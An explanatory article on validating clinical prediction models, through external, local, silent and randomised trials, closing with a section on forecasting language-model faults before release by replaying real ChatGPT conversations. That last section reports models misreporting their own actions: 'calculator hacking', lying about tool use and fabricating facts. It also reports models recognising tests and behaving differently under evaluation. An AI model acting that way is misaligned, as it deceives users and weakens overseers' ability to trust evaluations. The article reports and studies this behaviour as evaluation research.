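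If tuning gives every hospital a slightly different model, a good result at Emory shows that Epic's method of building and tuning models worked there, but it is weaker evidence about the model that a hospital in Ohio or Texas will use. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning, which a small hospital might take years to collect.

#### Easy comparisons

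MetroHealth's higher AUROC doesn't prove that the model works better there than at Michigan, because AUROC depends on which patients are included. In Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 for all encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure is higher because 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was very rare among these. If you pick one patient with sepsis and one without at random, about two-thirds of the time the first was ill enough to be admitted and the second went home, and most models would rank that pair correctly.

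The typical encounter lasted about 5 hours at MetroHealth and Emory, 22 hours at Michigan and 30 in Oregon. MetroHealth and Emory, which had the highest AUROCs, therefore probably had more brief emergency visits, which are easy to rule out. Wong and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the model is better at detecting infections patients have on arrival than those they develop in hospital. Comparing only admitted patients at each site would help show how much of the difference in AUROC remains.

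### Scoring by encounter or by prediction

The AUROCs in the four-system test were calculated by encounter, counting each patient's visit or stay once. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and each score can trigger an alert. The AUROC can also be calculated by prediction, which counts every score separately and compares it with whether sepsis followed within a set time, such as 4 hours. Calculated this way, the AUROC at the four systems was between 0.75 and 0.86.

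Tuttle and colleagues found a much larger difference. At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the results were:

| | By encounter | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

The encounter score for a patient with sepsis was the highest score in the 8 hours before onset, so any earlier false alarms were ignored. For a patient without sepsis, it was the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than 5 hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

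Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared patients who had been in hospital equally long. Pooling all hours can raise the AUROC of a model that gives new arrivals higher scores, since most sepsis occurs early. The hourly method, along with the lack of local tuning, may partly explain why their figure of 0.62 is so far below the others.

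The better method depends on how the hospital will use the model. Scoring by encounter suits a model that helps a nurse keep a list of patients to watch, while scoring by prediction suits one that interrupts a doctor with alerts that call for immediate action. In the four-system test, staff would have to check 4 to 8 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at any later point in the stay, but 21 to 35 to find one who developed it within 12 hours.

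Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an 8-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC by prediction dropped to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later, correct alert. A validation should therefore score the alerts that staff will receive, with any silencing rule in place.

### How other models have done

Epic's other tools show how widely the results of external validation can vary. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of four of them:

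| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on a hospital ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year or so | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool's average result barely dropped, though its results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The mortality tool's drop is partly due to which patients were included. Two of its three tests included only cancer patients and gave AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older and gave 0.82, still below Epic's figure. The true averages for all these tools could be lower if hospitals were less likely to publish poor results.

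Calibration tends to vary more between sites than ranking does. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting covid-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, and in a new group it could be between 0.63 and 0.87. On average there were 65% as many deaths as the model predicted, but in a new group the figure could be between 23% and 189%. A hospital that used the predictions to plan its beds might have prepared for about four times as many deaths as occurred, or for about half as many.

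Most models are never tested this way. *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025) followed a random sample of 109 papers that introduced clinical models between 1995 and 2020. Later studies externally validated the models from only 18 of these papers (17%). The developers of 34 models replied to a survey, and 17 said that clinicians had used their model in practice. Only 4 of those 17 models had a published external validation after development.

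The sample excludes newer machine-learning methods, and the citation search may have missed some studies. Developers whose models are in use may also have been more willing to reply. The last figure is just as worrying despite these limitations, because it concerns models that clinicians were using on patients.

### Recurring local validation

With results this varied, one successful external validation is only weak evidence that a model will work at other sites. Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can finish validating a model, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They also criticise calling a model valid once its AUROC passes a threshold such as 0.7 or 0.8, and see no scientific basis for such thresholds.

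One of their examples is EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, the death rate in Great Britain and Ireland fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline. Evaluators who checked only ranking could have approved the model in any of those years, even though by the end it predicted nearly three times as many deaths as occurred.

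*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing external validation with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own past records, then run it on current patients without acting on the results, and adjust it if necessary. The hospital would repeat the tests for as long as the model is in use. Software companies already monitor their models this way.

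The case Youssef and colleagues make for local testing is strongest for models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works, such as the times at which staff order tests. They argue that we should not expect a readmission model to work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between them. A local test also measures performance on the patients the hospital actually treats, so nobody has to judge whether another hospital is similar enough.

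Labeling is the main cost. If doctors need 15 minutes to read each record and decide whether the patient had sepsis, and 3% of patients have it, finding 100 cases takes more than 800 hours. The hospital has to pay for this again each time it repeats the test. Reviewing a weighted sample with more high-risk patients would reduce the work. An automated definition of sepsis costs much less, but the Massachusetts results show that the choice of definition alone can change the AUROC by 0.09.

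A more basic problem for small hospitals is that they collect cases slowly. Two small rural hospitals in the Massachusetts study together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need about 11 months to collect 100 cases, and a change in the model's performance could go unnoticed for most of that time. Results for small groups of patients would take far longer. Even across all nine hospitals, only 36 sepsis cases were in patients whose race was recorded as multiracial or other.

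Repeated testing can also mislead a hospital when a model works and doctors act on its predictions. Suppose it correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk, and doctors respond with a treatment that prevents half the expected cases. Only 20 patients fall ill, so the model seems to overestimate risk. If the hospital retrains it on these outcomes, the new version will give similar patients a 20% risk, and doctors may stop treating them. Van Calster and colleagues recommend monitoring and updating models but acknowledge this difficulty, which arises because nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment.

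If models are tested only locally, a hospital also has little evidence for choosing one before it pays to install it. Tests at many sites can show how much a model's performance varies and at which kinds of hospital it does poorly, and they can provide enough cases to study small groups of patients. They can also help a hospital interpret its own result. An AUROC of 0.75 among admitted patients would be a warning sign if similar hospitals get 0.85, but not if they all get 0.75.

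The two approaches are compatible. Van Calster and colleagues recommend both testing a model at many sites and testing it locally before a hospital starts using it. Wong and colleagues ran the same analysis at each of their four health systems and pooled the results without sharing patient data. If hospitals repeated such an analysis every year, each would learn how well the model worked on its own patients, and small hospitals could also use the results from the others.

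## Testing on live cases

Almost every test described so far can use stored records, which hospital staff have had time to complete and correct. A prospective test runs the model on new cases as they arrive, before anyone knows their outcomes. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model this way.

### What live data add

Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 9:30. If the hospital files the result under the time of the draw, a retrospective test of a prediction at 8:30 will include a result that nobody had yet. In a live test, the model makes the prediction without that result. Stored records may also contain diagnosis codes added at discharge, or the corrected version of a weight that a nurse first entered wrongly. An analyst can reconstruct what the hospital knew at 8:30, but only if the records show when each value arrived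 or changed.

Live data feeds also have their own faults. A field may arrive empty, or a laboratory may change its units without telling anyone. Such changes in the measurement process may not appear in a data set extracted and cleaned for research.

Researchers who test prospectively can also set the label definition and the alert threshold before any outcomes exist, so they can't pick the ones that make the model look best. Researchers can set both before a retrospective test too, but readers then have to trust that nobody had looked at the outcomes.

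### How a silent trial works

The safest prospective test is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees its outputs. The steps are:

1. Connect a fixed version of the model to the live data feed.
2. Write down the label, the threshold, the number of cases needed, and the result that would stop the project.
3. Run the model on every eligible case as it arrives. Store the inputs, the output, the time and the model's version.
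4. Hide the outputs from everyone who treats the patients.
5. Wait for the outcomes, then label the cases without looking at the outputs.
6. Score the model for all patients and for each important group.
7. Extract the same cases from the hospital's records later, run the model again, and compare the two sets of results.

The last step distinguishes a fault in the feed from a change in the patients. If the model does well on the later extract but badly on the inputs stored at the time, a change in the patients can't be the reason, because both sets of inputs come from the same patients with the same labels.

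Hospitals can also use a silent trial to choose risk thresholds, check data security and test how the model fits into staff routines (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence, in context*). For example, before sending any alerts, a hospital can count how many each nurse would have received per shift.

### A silent trial of a kidney model

Infants with hydronephrosis have a swollen kidney because urine doesn't drain properly. Some recover on their own and others need surgery. Finding out which infants need it can take years of repeated ultrasound scans, and sometimes an invasive test with a radioactive tracer. A team in Toronto built a model to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys were obstructed, meaning the child eventually needed surgery. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe what happened when they ran the model on live cases.

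The original data covered 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients, counting each kidney once per scan. On a random fifth of these data, the model's AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients' scans while doctors treated those patients as usual.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
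| First silent trial (523 kidneys) | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same kidneys, with age and side added as inputs | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same kidneys and inputs, with images saved in the original format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial (711 new kidneys), after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model classed every kidney as obstructed, and its ranking was no better than chance. The team considered several possible causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. Among obstructed kidneys, 42% were on the right side, compared with 36% before. The images also looked different, even though the team had cropped and normalised them in the same way.

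The differences in age and side were both statistically significant, but adding them to the model as inputs hardly helped. The main cause of the drop in performance was the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.85 with age and side as inputs and 0.84 without them. Most of the drop therefore came from the measurement process, and very little came from the change in patients.

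Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, say that the Toronto team could have saved time by reviewing the differences between the populations before the trial. They may be right about the file format, since checking a few live files would have revealed it. But a review that compared only the patients would have found the age difference and probably mistaken it for the cause.

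The AUROC of 0.85 is somewhat too high because the team found the fix by experimenting on the same cases. The second silent trial avoided this problem by using new scans. Kwong and colleagues retrained the model on the original and first-trial data, and its AUROC on the new scans was 0.91. It still raised many false alarms because the threshold was meant to catch at least 90% of obstructed kidneys. Among 711 kidneys, 75 of them obstructed, the model would flag about 73 of the obstructed ones and roughly 290 others, a positive predictive value of 20%.

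The estimates for small groups are also uncertain. The 75 obstructed kidneys came from only 28 children, and the reported sensitivity of 100% for girls is based on six kidneys.

### What most silent trials leave out

Few silent trials report this much. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that described a silent trial. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, sensitivity and positive predictive value. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians on site found to be true, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The studies also focused less on how staff would use the model or what patients thought of it.

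The field has no formal guidelines for silent trials, and researchers don't agree on what to call them. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov says that some trials used measures with no clinical value and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. McCradden, a co-author of the review who leads an international project to write guidance, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

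The lack of checking is the most serious of these gaps. A silent trial that takes its labels from routine records uses live inputs, but its labels come from the same source as before and omit any cases that source misses. Even the Toronto trial defined obstruction by whether surgeons operated, so it would count a kidney that needed surgery but didn't get it as unobstructed.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

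Sometimes most patients have no label. Joshi and colleagues give the example of structural heart disease, which doctors diagnose with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. A model might detect the disease from an electrocardiogram, which is much cheaper and more common. But only patients who also had an echocardiogram have a label, and doctors order that scan for people they already suspect of having heart disease. The disease is more common among these patients than among everyone with an electrocardiogram, so the model's positive predictive value may be much lower when a hospital uses it to screen everybody than when it is tested on labelled patients.

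Deployment can make this worse, because the model may then decide who gets the confirming test. Suppose a model screens 10,000 people and flags 500, all of whom then get an echocardiogram. The scan confirms the disease in 300 of them, and nobody scans the other 9,500. The records contain 300 known cases, all of which the model flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% however many cases it missed.

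A random audit can repair this. The hospital chooses 475 of the 9,500 unflagged people at random, which is one in twenty, and scans them too. If 19 have the disease, the rate among unflagged people is about 4%, which implies 380 missed cases. The estimated sensitivity is

300 / (300 + 380) = 44%.

The audit sample is fairly small, so this figure is uncertain. The usual 95% interval for the 4% runs from about 2.2% to 5.8%, or 213 to 547 missed cases, which puts the sensitivity between roughly 35% and 59%. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many scans.

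The hospital must choose whom to scan at random. If doctors scanned the 475 unflagged people who worried them most, they would find more than 19 cases, and multiplying by twenty would overestimate the number missed. The hospital can still scan a larger share of the people who scored just below the threshold if the analyst weights the results, as with double labelling.

An audit is harder to justify when the confirming test is dangerous or painful. Researchers may then have to wait until missed cases are diagnosed. Breast screening programmes do this by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. In a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women, screening with AI support produced 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 when two radiologists read each scan without AI, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported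 mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the trial had already shown that AI support found 29% more cancers, but a count of cancers found can't show how many the screening missed. Waiting for interval cancers can take up to two years.

### When people act on predictions

A silent trial measures how well a model predicts outcomes when nobody uses its predictions. Once doctors see the predictions, they may treat patients differently and so change the outcomes. In a randomised trial at a Thai hospital, for example, a sepsis alert raised the share of septic patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*.

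Successful treatment can make a good model seem to overestimate risk, as in the earlier retraining example, and can also make a useful alarm look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will fall ill under ordinary care. In a silent trial, a model flags 150 patients, including 80 of the 100, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 53%. The hospital then turns on the alerts, and doctors treat everyone the model flags. If treatment prevents 60 of the 80 expected illnesses in this group, only 20 flagged patients fall ill, along with the 20 patients the model missed. Although the model's predictions haven't changed, its sensitivity now appears to be 50% (20 of 40) and its positive predictive value 13% (20 of 150).

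*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of the side effects. The centre uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts poor survival for them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients whom treatment helps.

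Suppose the centre has 500 patients with fast-growing tumours and 500 with slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40% of the fast group and 60% of the slow group survive six months. Without it, survival drops to 20% in the fast group and stays at 60% in the slow group. The new rule causes 100 extra deaths within six months, and the model's AUROC goes up.

| | AUROC before doctors use the model | AUROC afterwards | Bad outcomes before | Bad outcomes afterwards |
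|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful alarm | 0.86 | 0.68 | 100 illnesses | 40 illnesses |
| Harmful radiotherapy rule | 0.60 | 0.71 | 500 deaths | 600 deaths |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove several results about a simple case in which the model divides patients into two groups, and the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. Suppose the treatment never does harm and the hospital now reserves it for the group with the better prognosis. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the group with the worse prognosis loses the treatment and may do even worse. If it used to treat no one, the group with the better prognosis gains the treatment and may do even better. The gap between the groups therefore stays the same or widens, so the AUROC can't fall. A higher AUROC means either harm or benefit, and nobody can tell which without knowing how the hospital treated patients before.

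Good calibration after deployment doesn't show that a model helps patients either. If the predicted risks matched both groups' outcomes before deployment and still match them afterwards, the outcomes can't have changed, because the predictions haven't. So either doctors treat the same patients as before, or the treatment makes no difference to the outcomes of those whose care changed. This proof covers only the outcome that the model predicts, so van Amsterdam and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. A model that let doctors stop giving an ineffective treatment would stay calibrated and still spare patients the side effects.

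Real hospitals have more than two kinds of patient and rarely treat everyone alike, so a change in AUROC alone can't show whether patients benefited or were harmed. But the danger is realistic. Doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients who seem likely to do badly. As *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out, if doctors withdraw treatment because they consider it futile, the patient's death will seem to prove them right. A model trained on such deaths could then make the same prediction more confidently.

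### Why randomising use of the model answers the question

To learn whether a model helps, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same patients without it. Let Y₁ be a patient's outcome if the clinician has the model and Y₀ the outcome if not. Nobody can observe both for one patient. But if chance decides which clinicians get the model, the two groups of patients will be alike on average in every other respect, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates

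E[Y₁] − E[Y₀],

which is the average effect of giving clinicians the model. The estimate doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, on how doctors respond to it, or on how the hospital treated patients before.

In a trial of the useful alarm with 1,000 patients in each group, about 40 patients would become ill with the model and 100 without it. In a trial of the radiotherapy rule with groups of the same size, about 600 would die with the model and 500 without it. If the model also runs silently in the control group, the trial can measure its accuracy on patients whose care it hasn't affected. The alarm's sensitivity in that group would still be 80%.

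Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising clinicians instead of individual patients. A doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start looking for the same warning signs in others, which would make the two groups harder to compare.

Comparing a hospital before and after it introduces a model is easier but much less convincing. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* describes a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that introduced Epic's deterioration model. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so some of the improvement came from having less severely ill patients. The rest may be due to the model or to other changes at those hospitals over the same period, such as better staffing or new treatments.

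### A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The patients were treated by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have access to an AI assistant and 51 to work without it. The assistant, which officers could ignore, used the language model GPT-4o to read their notes during each consultation, suggest diagnoses and treatments, and show a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious any problem seemed.

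The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned them after 3 and 14 days, and doctors who didn't know each patient's group decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show a benefit or rule out a modest one.

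The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. This is probably because the researchers randomised only 103 officers, so the two groups of patients came from different mixtures of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the assistant group but only 9% of those in the control group. Adjustment is appropriate here, but the estimate deserves some caution because adjustment reversed the direction of the result.

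The trial also shows how good advice can fail to change outcomes. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in just 28% of cases. A silent trial could have measured the quality of the advice, but not how officers responded to it.

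Some measures other than patients' health improved. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, reviewers rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher with the assistant. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents. These clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the assistant might help more in places with weaker care.

### How few devices reach this stage

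Trials that measure how AI medical devices affect patients' health are rare. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials linked to each AI device that the US FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
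| Trial results posted on the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes that matter to patients | 3 | 0.2% |

The last row counts trials whose main outcome was one such as death, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to function. Of the other 31 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for health, and 3 measured effects on how staff worked. The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but the paper's breakdown lists 4 as retrospective. Nearly three-quarters of the 34 trials had 500 patients or fewer, and only 9 reported results for any subgroup. Radiology had 1,059 authorised devices, of which 3 had trials.

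The true numbers are probably higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links on the FDA's summary pages, some of which they couldn't read in full, and they didn't systematically search for unregistered studies. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the shortage may be a general problem with medical devices. Not every device needs a trial with deaths as the outcome, and the case for one is weaker for a program that sharpens scans than for one that decides who gets treated. But the search would have to have missed a great many trials to change the overall finding.

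Regulation partly explains the shortage of prospective trials. Companies bring most AI medical devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, which doesn't require a new prospective trial. A company that runs a trial anyway pays for it, delays its product and risks a disappointing result.

### Cost, delay and model updates

Trials become very expensive when bad outcomes are rare. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of patients needed in each group is about

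7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the outcome without and with the model. If the model halves a failure rate of 2%, each group needs about 2,300 patients. If it cuts the rate by a tenth, to 1.8%, each group needs about 73,000. Randomising clinicians instead of patients raises these numbers further, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving. They report that finding modest effects on rare events such as hospital admission or death could take more than 100,000 patients.

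Most trials are much smaller. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a review of 31 randomised trials, found a median of 455 patients and a median follow-up of six months. Researchers need fewer patients if they measure something more common, such as how quickly septic patients receive antibiotics, but they then have to assume that the quicker treatment improves health. The Kenyan results make that kind of assumption look risky, since better treatment plans led to no clear fall in treatment failures.

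Delay is a particular problem for AI because developers replace their models so often. The Kenyan trial enrolled its first patient in April 2025, and its results were published 14 months later, when much stronger language models were available. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to clinical AI because they are slow and assume the product won't change. They propose adaptive trials, which can change as results come in, combined with continuous monitoring that triggers a formal trial when something seems wrong.

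Monitoring can't replace randomisation, since AUROC might fall because the model's alarms are useful. But a hospital can continue some randomisation with little extra effort. If it can't install a model on every ward at once, it can randomise the order and compare wards that have the model with wards still waiting for it. It can also test a rule for updating the model instead of a single version, though the result will be an average over all the versions used during the trial.

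A new version doesn't always need a new trial. The hospital can first run it silently alongside the old one and compare their alerts. If the two versions flag nearly the same patients at nearly the same times, the earlier trial probably still applies. If each flags 150 patients but only 90 are flagged by both, the new version will send alerts about 60 patients the old one would not have flagged, and the earlier trial can't show whether those alerts help.

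## Replaying real conversations before a language model is released

Before releasing a language model, developers want to know how often it will do something wrong, such as inventing a fact or helping someone plan a crime. Most test it on prompts written or chosen for the purpose. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a new model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on such tests, according to the company's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026).

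These tests can show what a model does when people try hard to make it misbehave, but not how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has tried to estimate that before release by replaying real conversations and having the new model write the replies.

### Why hand-made prompts give the wrong rate

People who write tests can only cover the faults they think of. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the model had learned a behavior called calculator hacking, which OpenAI was not yet tracking. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search.

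Test writers also choose difficult prompts, because most misbehaviour is too rare to show up in a few hundred ordinary ones. This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose one message in 1,000 is provocative. An old model misbehaves on 10% of the provocative messages and 0.01% of the rest, or about 20 times per 100,000 messages. A new model misbehaves on 5% of the provocative messages and 0.03% of the rest. The new model misbehaves half as often on a test of provocative prompts, but more often in real use, about 35 times per 100,000 messages.

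Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measured how far two well-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from real use by comparing them with 9,089 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts had a similarity to one another of 0.18 based on their words and 0.19 based on a neural network's representation of their meaning, but their similarity to real messages was only 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real messages.

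This shows only that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use. Real traffic also includes deliberate attacks, which the benchmarks were designed to resemble and may resemble closely. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check whether they do.

A small test would often miss rare faults even if its prompts were typical. AdvBench has 520 prompts. If they were a random sample of real messages and a model handled all of them safely, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.57% (at 95% confidence), or 570 per 100,000. Every fault that OpenAI tracked in GPT-5.4, a later model, was rarer than that.

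### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that this has made testing before release less reliable.

A model can look better than it is if it recognizes that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed some of the model's internal features, including one linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. This result is consistent with the model behaving well partly because it suspected a test, though suppressing such a feature might disrupt other things too.

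Models can also look worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results a lot. A false description shifted them in the opposite direction from a true one. So a developer can't correct a test score simply by assuming that a model does better when it recognizes a test.

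Models' recognition of tests is a growing problem. The trade news site Forkast reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Apollo therefore considered the model's low rate of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment, according to Transformer. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, recognising a test influenced one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

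### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take their test prompts from real conversations with the previous model. The steps are:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations, after removing details that could identify anyone.
2. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
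3. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
4. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for faults that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
5. Freeze a grader for each fault, meaning fixed instructions with which an AI model decides whether a reply shows it. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

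As in a silent trial, nobody acts on the new model's outputs, but the cases are stored rather than live. The earlier proof about historical data still applies to this method, which relies on the assumption that people will bring much the same conversations to the new model as to the old one.

Williams and colleagues applied this method to four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They studied only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception, such as lying about the results of a web search. They made the forecasts for the earlier releases retrospectively.

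### Predicting whether a fault will become more common

A developer deciding on a release may first want to know which faults will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. That test covers nine kinds of disallowed content. The results for faults whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold were:

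| New model | Replay got the direction right | Difficult prompts got it right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All three | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

Replay's advantage over the difficult prompts is smaller than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of zero on that part of the test, so the test predicted no change, which counted as a miss. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. Only the four GPT-5.4 cases come from forecasts the researchers fixed before looking at the outcomes.

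Still, the extremism result shows the weakness of the usual test. The real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a set of prompts that no model fails can't detect such a change.

### Predicting how common it will be

Replay also gives a forecast of the rate itself. The natural comparison is a forecast of no change, which simply reuses the previous model's rate. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

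| Fault | Replay forecast | No-change forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. Its worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21.

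Overall, replay did not beat the no-change forecast on the test Williams and colleagues had registered, which scores each forecast by how improbable it makes the observed count. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 faults but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, replay would do at least this well by chance about two-thirds of the time). A few common faults dominate the average. Replay would have come out ahead if fabricated facts were left out, and much further behind if lies about tools were.

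OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for replay across the releases, but the no-change forecast also had a median error of about 1.5-fold for GPT-5.4. The paper reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, for all releases together. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out at 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for no change. Both are high mainly because some faults are always much more common than others.

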